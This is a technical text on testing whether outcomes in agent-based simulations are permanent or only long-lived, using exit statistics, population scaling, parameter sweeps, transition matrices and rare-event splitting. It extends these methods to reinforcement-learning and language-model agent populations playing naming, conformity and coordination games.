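At β = 3 only one exit in 250 uses the narrow route, so a modeller with 50 exits would probably never see it. *Self-optimized construction of transition rate matrices from accelerated atomistic simulations* (2018) describes a safeguard from materials science, which is to continue the high-noise simulation until the probability of having missed the route that matters at low noise is below about 5 per cent. Calculating that probability requires assuming a minimum width for routes, which is hard to justify for most social simulations. Recording the route of every exit is an easier but weaker precaution.

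Both noise levels must also be low enough for barriers to control the exits, as *Mathematical Analysis of Temperature Accelerated Dynamics* (2013) points out. The slope of 1.82 between β = 1 and β = 2 shows a mild effect of too much noise. With still more noise, the outcome may not exist.

Some long-lived states have no barrier in the potential. Aristoff and colleagues distinguish energetic barriers, which a process has to climb, from entropic barriers, where the process has to find a narrow way out by chance. The unanimity game with 20 agents has an entropic barrier. A run that starts in disagreement takes about a million steps to reach unanimity at β = 0 and still takes half a million when β is very large. A flat plot therefore doesn't mean that the state is short-lived or that it is permanent.

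### Adding agents

An outcome that ends after a million steps with 20 agents may effectively last forever with 200. A modeller can check this by repeating the exit test with more agents while keeping the rules and the noise fixed. The modeller should measure time in turns per agent, or a larger population will look slower simply because each agent moves less often.

These are exact averages for the safe–risky game when everyone meets everyone and errs 5 per cent of the time.

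| Agents | Mistakes needed to leave all-risky | Average steps to all-safe | Turns per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5,100 | 510 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.8 million | 90,000 |
| 40 | 16 | 170 billion | 4 billion |

Each doubling of the population doubles the number of mistakes needed, so the lifetime grows exponentially. All-risky is metastable in every row, but in a large population no simulation could distinguish it from a permanent outcome. *Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2023) reports similar growth in simulations of cooperation on networks. For some parameter values, convergence takes astronomically long in large populations, and cooperators and defectors coexist until then.

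When agents interact only with near neighbours, adding agents can shorten the lifetime instead. In the grid model of Rikvold and colleagues, a patch of the favoured state grows once it reaches a critical size by chance. In a small grid, the first such patch takes over the whole grid. Quadrupling the area makes these patches appear four times as often, so the average lifetime falls to a quarter. In a large grid, many patches appear and meet, and the lifetime no longer depends on the grid's size.

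The spread of exit times distinguishes these two cases. In the small grid, the standard deviation of the exit times is about equal to their mean, as with any constant exit rate. In the large grid, all the runs leave the starting state at nearly the same time, and doubling the side of a square grid halves the relative spread. A large local system can therefore fail the constant-rate check even though its starting state is metastable in the ordinary sense. The bound of 3/(nT) is also unsafe for such a system, because a hundred runs without an exit may all be about to leave.

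The result of a size test holds only for the noise level at which the modeller ran it. As the population grows, the wait can stay bounded on one side of Kreindler and Young's critical noise level and increase exponentially on the other. Size can also change which outcome dominates in the long run. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes a model in which adding players at a fixed noise level moves the population from one equilibrium to the other and then back.

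Very small populations create a separate problem when agents have three or more actions. An outcome in which several actions coexist may need a larger population for its pattern to form. In a small population, one of the actions can die out by chance first, and the modeller would then conclude that the outcome is unstable even though it never formed.

### Starting from opposite outcomes

A modeller can start one set of runs at each suspected outcome and watch whether the two sets become statistically alike, instead of waiting for individual runs to exit. In the keyboard game with β = 3, the share of runs at DVORAK/DVORAK differs between the sets as follows.

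| Step | Started at DVORAK/DVORAK | Started at QWERTY/QWERTY | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| 1,000 | 97% | 69% | 27 points |
| 3,000 | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded shares.) By step 3,000 the starting point hardly matters, and the remaining gap is too small to detect with 200 runs in each set. If a gap persists, its rate of decline helps estimate how long it will last. With β = 6 the gap is still 97 points after 10,000 steps, but the three-point decline is evidence that it will eventually close, on a time scale of about 300,000 steps. A gap of exactly 100 points supports only the zero-exit bound.

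Two sets of runs can merge even if their common outcome is not permanent. Both may have moved to a state that lasts longer than the others but eventually ends too. The runs may also agree on the recorded quantity while differing in something else, and a third outcome can go unnoticed if neither set started near it.

When interaction is local, the modeller can use a quicker version of the test. The modeller starts each half of the network in a different outcome, lets the halves develop separately until their patterns have formed, and then connects them. If the boundary moves steadily in one direction, the outcome losing ground is at best metastable in a large system, because a big enough patch of the other would spread through it. The boundary's speed does not show how long such a patch would take to form by chance.

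### Sweeping a parameter up and down

Another approach is to change a payoff slowly in one direction and then back. If the outcome at a given payoff depends on the direction of change, the model shows hysteresis. A plot of the outcome against the payoff then forms a loop.

Suppose two logit agents with β = 6 earn x each if both use DVORAK and 4 − x each if both use QWERTY. A run starts with both agents using QWERTY and x = 1, and x then rises steadily to 3 and falls back to 1. The layouts are equally good at x = 2, but the agents switch only after x has passed 2, both on the way up and on the way down.

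| Steps in each direction | x at which half the runs have switched to DVORAK | x at which half have switched back |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.82 | 1.18 |
| 200,000 | 2.44 | 1.56 |
| 2 million | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| 20 million | 2.02 | 1.98 |

A single sweep at any of the first three speeds would show a clear loop, which a modeller could mistake for evidence of two permanent outcomes. Repeating the sweep more slowly shows that the loop is closing. With exact best responses, the loop would stay at full width at every speed, because an agent that switches alone earns nothing.

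A loop that keeps its width does not prove that the outcome is permanent. At β = 20, only about one run in 2,000 would switch on the way up even in the slowest of these sweeps, so the results would look the same as if agents made no mistakes. The loop narrows only with the logarithm of the sweep time, so detecting very long lifetimes this way requires much longer sweeps.

Sweeping a parameter too fast can also cause a misleading jump. Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models*, distinguish sudden changes caused by noise, by a parameter crossing a threshold, and by a parameter changing so fast that the system cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium. A jump of the last kind would not occur in a slower sweep, so it isn't evidence that the original outcome had become unstable at that parameter value. This is another reason to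 use at least two speeds.

### Estimating a transition matrix

When a model has many outcomes, testing them one by one is laborious. The modeller can instead sort all states into groups, count how often runs go from each group to each other group in τ steps, and convert the counts into a matrix of transition probabilities. The number τ is the lag. One eigenvalue of the matrix is always 1. Any other real eigenvalue λ close to 1 indicates a slow change between groups, with a time scale of

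t = −τ / ln λ.

(A complex eigenvalue of size close to 1 indicates a persistent cycle instead.)

The estimated time scale depends on how the profiles are grouped. In the keyboard game with β = 3, the exact time scale is 770 steps. If a modeller records only the first agent's layout, each mismatched profile falls into the same group as one of the equilibria.

| Lag | Estimated time scale |
|---|---|
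| 1 step | 385 steps |
| 10 steps | 700 steps |
| 100 steps | 762 steps |

With a lag of one step, the estimate is half the correct value because many of the recorded switches are brief departures that reverse immediately. At longer lags, these departures have already ended by the time the state is next recorded. *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023) reports similar errors for a small protein, where direct counting between groups gave time scales about 40 per cent too short on average.

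The usual check is to increase the lag until the time scales stop changing. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) notes that this is not a strict test and adds the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, in which the matrix for lag τ, raised to the power k, should equal the matrix estimated directly for lag kτ. In the keyboard example, the one-step matrix predicts that 7 per cent of the initial difference between the groups remains after 1,000 steps. The actual figure is 27 per cent, so the grouping fails the test at a lag of one step.

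Helfmann and colleagues show why modellers need to group states carefully in agent-based models. In one of their examples, ten agents form two blocks of five, and each agent tends to follow the majority of its neighbours. The model has 1,024 states but spends most of its time in four regions, defined by whether most agents in each block are active. Grouping states by the total number of active agents would merge the two regions in which the blocks disagree. Helfmann and colleagues use a method that finds, from the simulated data, suitable coordinates for grouping states, so the modeller doesn't have to guess them.

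No grouping can make up for transitions that never occurred in the runs. If no run crosses between two groups, the estimated matrix has two eigenvalues of exactly 1, whether or not the separation is permanent. In *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that specialists on such models disagree about much of the practice. Bowman recommends adding one divided by the number of groups to every count. This helps stabilise a large matrix, but it would be a mistake here, because with two groups and 10,000 steps in each, it would produce an exit rate of about 1 in 20,000 from no exits at all.

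In the same collection, Giangreco and Caflisch warn that a matrix built from runs that are too short mostly reflects the choice of starting points and does not show whether the runs have converged. They also object to forcing transition counts between groups to be equal in both directions when sampling is incomplete. This objection is even stronger for games without a potential function, because a best-response cycle has more transitions in one direction than the other even in the long run.

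### Splitting a rare exit into stages

Raising the noise changes the model and may change the path by which the simulation leaves an outcome. Splitting methods estimate how often rare exits occur at the original noise level by dividing the path into stages, each common enough to simulate.

When the 20 agents in the table above are all playing risky, an attempt to leave that state begins whenever one agent switches to safe by mistake. The attempt succeeds if the number of agents playing safe reaches 12, and fails if everyone returns to risky first. Only about one attempt in 32,000 succeeds, but each stage succeeds far more often. Half of all attempts go from one safe agent to two, and 49 per cent of those go on to three. The hardest stage, from seven safe agents to eight, still succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

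The modeller simulates 1,000 attempts at each stage, starting each from a copy of a state that an earlier run reached, and multiplies the success rates. The product is the probability that an attempt ends in a complete exit, here about 1 in 32,000. A failed attempt lasts about 56 steps on average, including the wait for the next one to begin, so the estimated lifetime is 32,000 × 56, or about 1.8 million steps, as in the table. This estimate has a relative error of about 17 per cent and takes less than a million steps of simulation. Waiting for enough complete exits to match that precision would take about 64 million steps.

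*Extreme events in transitional turbulence* (2021) uses a version that chooses the stages automatically. It runs N attempts, discards the K that made the least progress, and replaces them with new branches from the others. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − K/N. The paper calculates the average exit time from the lengths of failed and successful attempts. It observes that neither kind of attempt is especially long and that failed attempts make up nearly all of the lifetime.

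The method's weak point is its measure of progress. If the easiest way out begins with a step that registers as a retreat on this measure, the method discards the runs that would have escaped, and the outcome appears to last longer than it does. A modeller should repeat the calculation with a different measure and check that the answers agree. They should also check that the successful runs do not all descend from one or two early attempts.

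Pal and colleagues examine an alternative that pushes the simulation away from states it has already visited, then corrects the exit times for the push. It depends on a similar choice, the variable along which to push. When that variable described the transition poorly, the standard correction systematically gave the wrong rate. When this correction errs, it usually makes exits seem too rare. Fitting a second parameter, which measures how much of the push helped, removed most of the error when the push was gentle.

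### From the first run to a verdict

A modeller can combine the tests in the following order, and stop as soon as one of them gives an answer.

1. **Read the rules.** If agents play exact best responses, search the profiles that the run can still reach. If none lies outside the suspected outcome, the outcome is permanent. If every action always has positive probability, no single profile is, and only its lifetime remains to be found.
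2. **Start 100 or more runs at each suspected outcome.** If the sets merge within T steps on several different measures, treat T as warm-up. The outcomes were temporary.
3. **If they stay apart, count completed exits.** With 30 or more and a steady rate, call the outcome metastable and report its average lifetime, with an error of about 18 per cent for 30 exits.
4. **If the rate is not steady, find out why before averaging.** For a falling rate, divide the outcome into smaller groups and estimate a transition matrix. For a rising one, lengthen the runs until most have left.
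5. **If there are few exits or none, report the bound and look for exits indirectly.** Measure exit times at three or more higher noise levels, recording the route each time, and use splitting at the original level. If the two estimates disagree, trust neither until the routes explain the difference. Where the model has a natural parameter to vary, sweeps at two or more speeds offer a further check.
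6. **Repeat the test with two larger populations** before applying the result to any size other than the one simulated.
7. **If nothing produces an exit, give the verdict as a number.** A statement such as "lasts at least 333,000 steps, assuming a constant exit rate" is one that a longer simulation can check.

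## Repeated-run experiments with learning and language-model agents

Nearly all the agents discussed so far follow rules that a modeller wrote down, but many recent simulations use agents that get their behaviour from training. A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error during training. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, picks an action after reading a description of the game. The theorems about best responses apply to such agents only by analogy, unless someone has measured how they respond.

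### Whether these agents best-respond

Researchers often study convergence with the naming game. Two agents each choose a name without seeing the other's choice, and both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Everyone using the same name is a pure Nash equilibrium, and agents earn the same points whichever name it is. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play this game with a short memory of their own past interactions. They also measured how one model, Llama 3.1 70B, responds to particular memories when the only names are Q and M.

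| What the agent remembers | How often it makes this choice next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | M, 51% |
| It chose Q and its partner chose M | M, 95% |
| It chose M and its partner chose Q | Q, 99.5% |
| Two mismatches, in which partners chose M and then Q | Q, 45% |
| Two mismatches, in which partners chose Q and then M | M, 85% |
| Two matches on Q | Q, 98.9% |
| Two matches on M | M, 99.9% |

After one interaction, the model almost always plays a best response to its partner's last choice. After two mismatches, it follows the partner's latest choice 85 per cent of the time if that choice was M but only 45 per cent if it was Q, although the payoffs are symmetric and the model had no detectable preference between the names at the start.

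It also makes mistakes unevenly, abandoning Q about 1 per cent of the time after two matches and M about a tenth as often. Bergin and Lipman showed that such differences can determine which equilibrium a process selects. Based on payoffs alone, Q and M would tie, but the measured responses favour M.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compares two explanations of how the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash chose names in the naming game. Under fictitious play, the model picks the name its partners chose most often within its memory. Under reinforcement learning, it picks the name with the highest average payoff. Fictitious play fitted the choices better at every memory length. But the prompt included an instruction to work out from the history which name was most likely to succeed, which is close to an instruction to best-respond. The model might behave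 differently without it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the payoffs altogether. They showed each agent which of two opinions every other agent held and asked which it supported. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the curve

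P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the first opinion's lead as a share of the population, h is the model's own leaning, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. This is the formula for logit dynamics, with m + h as the payoff of the first opinion and −(m + h) as the payoff of the second. Because the agents' measured responses fit this formula, the theory of metastable states applies to them, even though they received no payoffs.

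Other models ignore payoffs they are supposed to respond to. Qian (2026) reports in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters spread its choices almost evenly over 16 positions, regardless of their payoffs. Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, moved to the positions with high payoffs.

Agents can also come to behave alike without best-responding. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 17 writing conventions among agents that shared a wiki, such as whether to put a separator in large numbers. A model in which agents copy forms already in use, or fall back on their own habits, closely reproduced how often two uses matched. Habit mattered most for capitalisation and number formats.

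*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) studies communities on a social platform for AI agents. The language of some communities became more uniform over 18 weeks, but long-standing members showed no significant trend toward uniformity in any of them. The change came from which agents were active, so modellers studying an open population should follow the same agents over time before concluding that they adapted.

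### Pairing agents from separate training runs

A reinforcement learner's behaviour may depend on millions of parameters, so comparing their final values in two training runs reveals little about whether the runs reached the same outcome. A more useful test is to have agents from different runs play together.

Lanctot and colleagues introduced such a test, called joint-policy correlation, in 2017. They trained the same pair of agents five times with different seeds, then paired each run's first agent with every run's second agent. If D is the average reward of partners that trained together and O is the average reward of partners from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. In a laser-tag game, the loss was about 34 per cent on a small map and 72 per cent on a larger one.

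Suppose each run of a pure coordination game settles on one of K equally likely conventions, and agents that follow different conventions earn nothing. Two runs agree with probability 1/K, so the expected loss is 1 − 1/K, or 50 per cent for two conventions. The full table of results is more informative than the average, because runs with compatible conventions show up in it as groups that do well with one another. With only five runs, though, the test can easily miss a convention. Even if all five are compatible, other conventions could still have a combined probability of up to 45 per cent.

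Hengyuan Hu and co-authors made this kind of test, now usually called cross-play, a standard measure in 2020. In one of their examples, two agents must pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. The tenth lever is safer with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one with a different reward.

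They also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents from one strong training method scored about 24 with the partners they trained with and about 2.5 with partners from other runs. Hu and co-authors then trained agents to do well even when the partner's labels for equivalent actions were shuffled, which discourages arbitrary conventions. Combined with an extra prediction task during training, this raised the score with partners from other runs to about 22.

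Cross-play scores can drop because agents meet unfamiliar situations, even when their conventions are compatible. In 2025, Tobias Gessler and co-authors studied Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Agents from separate runs coordinated well once their training included situations that unfamiliar partners might create. Most of the earlier failures had come from situations that the agents had never seen. In the same year, Kunal Jha and co-authors found that training with a single partner across many kitchens also improved play with strangers. A modeller who finds a drop should therefore check whether the agents disagree in familiar situations or fail only in new ones.

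Agents trained in larger groups can come to agree within a run, but this does not show whether separate runs would agree with each other. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural agents to communicate about images, with about 100,000 interactions per agent. Average communication success fell slightly with population size, from 99 to 96 per cent, while the measure of shared conventions stayed between 91 and 92 per cent. Pairing agents from different populations would show whether each population had invented its own language.

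### How language models settle on a name

In their main experiment, Ashery and colleagues gave 24 copies of one model a choice of ten letters and a memory of five interactions. They ran it 40 times each with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 times with Llama 2. The populations converged on a single letter, within 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. Different runs settled on different letters, some much more often than others.

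Uneven results can arise by chance when there are few runs. If all ten letters were equally likely to win, an average of about one letter would have no wins in 20 runs, and some letter would win five or more times in about 39 per cent of 20-run sets.

The measured responses are stronger evidence of bias than the shares alone. With only Q and M available, none of the four models had a detectable preference before its first interaction, yet their populations settled on one name more often than the other. The table above shows how this can happen. Random pairings give agents different memories, and the model's responses to some of those memories favour M. More agents then encounter M in successful interactions, which makes them more likely to use it again. This raises the probability that the population settles on M, though the outcome of any single run still depends on chance.

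A model may also favour a name from the start. When all 26 letters were available, populations consistently settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. A modeller can detect this preference by testing a single agent, but the bias towards M appears only when agents have some history.

### How group size changes the odds

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, made much larger experiments possible by running simulations without calling the model at each step. An agent that remembers up to five interactions with two possible words has 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded a model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then ran the simulations from these tables. The results closely matched runs that used the model directly.

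They did this for four models and 11 word pairs. For one pair with GPT-4o, the favoured word won the following shares of the runs that reached agreement.

| Agents | Share of runs won by the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100%, to three digits |

In a small group, a few early coincidences can fill most agents' memories with the same word. In a large group, such coincidences average out, and the model's bias determines which word wins. The group size at which the same word wins every run ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A modeller who tests ten agents could therefore find two outcomes in a system that has only one at larger sizes.

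But an outcome can stop appearing in repeated runs and still be stable. Flint and colleagues analysed the limit of an infinitely large population and found that, for some pairs of words, agreement on either word is stable, but runs that start with empty memories all fall into the same basin of attraction. To find the other outcome, a modeller would have to start some runs with agents that already agree on the less favoured word.

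In a few cases, the population never agreed. In large groups of Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", both unanimous states were unstable, so the population kept using a mix of both words.

Group size can also change the game itself. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for social dilemmas and turn them into code. They could then test each strategy against every possible record of the opponents' play for up to six rounds, rather than guess its responses. They also simulated users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low.

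In one of the games, group size matters because agents in larger groups gain more by not contributing. Each contribution to a shared fund costs 1 and returns 2/n to every member of a group of n. Withholding a contribution therefore gains 1 − 2/n within a single round, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Agents adapt by imitation, a rule Willis and colleagues chose, so the outcome depends on that rule as well as on what the models wrote.

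### Networks and memory

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents on eight networks in which every agent has three neighbours. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations of network and memory length 18 times. Each run lasted 1,600 pairwise interactions, or 200 per agent on average.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call a network decentralised if it has short paths and little clustering, and centralised if it has tighter neighbourhoods or longer paths. They measured how long each run took to get close to its own final number of letters and stay there.

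| Network group | Memory | Interactions until the run settled | Matches in the last 50 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in the decentralised networks and sped it up in the centralised ones. However, the centralised networks agreed less, keeping more letters in use because each neighbourhood could settle on its own.

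Such a mixture can last under best response because an agent has no reason to switch letters when two of its three neighbours already use its own. A network can therefore be in equilibrium with several letters in use. Agents at the borders between neighbourhoods match less often, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found lower success for agents that connect separate parts of a network. But the models also make random choices, which could eventually shift a border. The study defines settling by the end of the run, so its 1,600 interactions can't show whether the mixture is permanent or only long-lived.

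In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the recorded response tables to study networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They ran each condition 1,000 times, or 300 times for the largest populations, for up to 100,000 rounds per run. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network. In 40 of those combinations, the same word won most runs under all conditions.

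The outcome reversed in the other two combinations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" and any agent could meet any other, they settled on "she" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger populations. When each agent had only four randomly assigned neighbours, they settled on "he" in 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. Chance in small groups can't explain the reversal, because it became stronger in larger populations.

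Agents usually took longer to agree on sparse networks, up to 12 times as long for one model. But sparse networks also led to agreement on one of the two word pairs that had remained mixed when any agent could meet any other. This effect disappeared when the simulation reshuffled the links before every interaction, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

### A pre-registered test of incentives

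Qian published his predictions and the criteria for judging them before running his two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8. One concerned betting markets, and the other tested how a population responds to competing incentives.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences in wealth growth match differences in information | Held, with a largest error of 0.046 against a limit of 0.05 |
| Extra information adds less when a group already has more, except in one specially designed case | Held |
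| A group's growth stays below a limit set by the uncertainty of the bets | Held |
| Better-informed agents end up richer in at least four of five markets | Held in four |
| Two equally informed agents end up equally rich | Failed |
| The population's distance from a target varies smoothly with the incentives | No verdict, because the required conditions never arose |
| One kind of incentive works better than the other | Inconclusive |

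The match between growth and information is a mathematical identity if agents report exact probabilities, so that result mainly tests how accurately the model reports them. The failed prediction illustrates path dependence. The agents often bet everything they had, so a single different choice could permanently ruin one of two equally informed agents.

In the population experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Agents at position 12 received 12g, and the payoff fell by g with each step away from it, reaching zero at position 0. Agents at position 0 received a separate bonus, γ, and agents also gained from choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian tried nine combinations of g and γ with eight seeds each, for 18 rounds per run.

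The predicted smooth relationship requires agents to stay spread out, but they clustered in all 72 runs. In the three combinations where γ was larger than 12g, every agent in every run went to position 0. Where 12g was much larger than γ, the agents gathered at or near position 12. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven runs ended near position 12 and one near position 0. Two other combinations also had one or two runs that ended differently from the rest.

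Such a jump would be expected of agents that best-respond, since they change position when another becomes more profitable. The single run near position 0 is harder to interpret. A regret test would show whether it had reached another equilibrium, and a longer run would show whether it stayed there.

Qian also reports, as an exploratory result, that raising γ by 0.5 had no useful effect, while lowering g by 0.5 moved all eight runs to position 0. But the two changes differ in size, because the first adds 0.5 to the bonus and the second takes 6 off the payment at position 12.

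Eight runs are also too few to rule out other outcomes, which could have a combined probability of up to 31 per cent even when all eight runs agree. The number of runs differs widely between these experiments.

| Experiment | Runs per condition | Chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | 8 | 66% |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | 18 | 40% |
| De Marzo and colleagues, for each starting point | 25 | 28% |
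| Ashery and colleagues, ten letters | 20 to 40 | 36% to 13% |
| Flint and colleagues, 24 agents | 1,000 | Practically zero |

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, cite reviews which found that nearly all studies that run simulations with language models report a single run. Their own simulation of a technology forum used 30 independent runs of 30 simulated days. They regard their agents as following social norms rather than maximising payoffs, so an equilibrium test would not suit their model. Comparing runs is still appropriate.

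### How long a convention lasts

Ashery and colleagues report that a population keeps a convention indefinitely once it has formed, but in their results, populations of Llama 3.1 agents that began in full agreement on the less favoured name switched to the other without outside influence. Full agreement at one moment is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

Many of the larger simulations stop too early to measure how long a convention lasts. In the group-size experiments, a run ends once at least 98 per cent of recent interactions have succeeded, so it shows only which convention forms first.

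De Marzo and colleagues tested persistence more directly by starting populations of 50 agents with different majorities, with 25 runs from each of seven starting points. For one politically contested pair of opinions, Gemma 3 27B agents always moved towards the same side from an even split. When the other side started with a moderate majority, some runs moved towards each side, and when it started with 45 of the 50 agents, virtually all runs stayed with it. For another pair, every run ended in favour of renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority.

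The measured curve predicts which pairs behave in each way. In a large population, an opinion that the model disfavours can persist if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B fell within the range where both opinions can last. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction with ten runs for each of 20 pairs per model, and the formula correctly identified which pairs' populations stayed and which returned. Even if none of ten runs leaves, the probability of leaving within that time could be as high as 26 per cent.

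In a finite population, these disfavoured majorities are metastable, and their expected lifetime grows with population size according to the formula for logit dynamics. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 96 per cent of agents hold the disfavoured opinion while the state lasts, and each additional 50 agents multiplies its expected lifetime by roughly 2,600. This estimate assumes that the model responds the same way in larger groups.

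The same populations also showed hysteresis when De Marzo and colleagues gradually changed the outside influence on them and then reversed the change. The majority opinion switched abruptly, which researchers call tipping. Some populations kept the new opinion after the influence ended, while others returned to the old one. This is good evidence that the effect of an influence can outlast the influence itself, even though the individual agents have no memory. But the experiment changed the influence at only one speed, so it does not show whether the hysteresis loop would narrow if the influence changed more slowly.

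A convention's stability also depends on the alternatives. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of competing conventions in large populations and found that the same convention could resist one rival and give way easily to another. Some conventions collapsed without outside pressure when a particular rival was available, while others could not be displaced by a given rival at all. For a few pairs, neither convention was stable. An experiment with two names therefore measures how long a convention lasts against one alternative, and adding a third name could make it collapse sooner.

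### Whether a run can be repeated

Researchers testing for rare exits often save a simulation partway through and continue from the copy. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that an apparently perfect copy may not continue as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which an agent's tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model to isolate the effect of copying.

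The restored copies were identical to the saved states and used the same seed as the original run. Yet their continuations differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The saved state did not include the position in the random-number sequence, so the copies restarted the sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 continuations matched the original.

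Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because all five copies of each state restarted from the same wrong position and so always agreed. The final grades also agreed in every case, since the program kept retrying failed tools until they worked. To check a copy, a modeller should compare its individual steps with those of the original run.

Runs paired by seed need the same random numbers, but when a modeller splits a rare escape into stages, the copies of a run need the same state and independent random numbers. Otherwise the copies would all follow one path, and the modeller would count a single escape many times.

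A modeller can't assume that a seed makes a language model repeatable when the model runs on another company's servers. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such service, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.

Qian dealt with this by storing every reply, so that anyone can repeat the analysis without calling the model again. The stored replies are enough to reproduce the original runs, but not to work out what would have happened after a different choice. The response tables of Flint and colleagues make that possible, because the modeller controls all the random numbers. The tables also allow exact calculation in the smallest case, where two agents meet only each other. Both agents have the same history seen from opposite sides, so the system has only 1,365 states. An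 ordinary computer can calculate its stationary distribution and the average lifetime of each convention without simulation.
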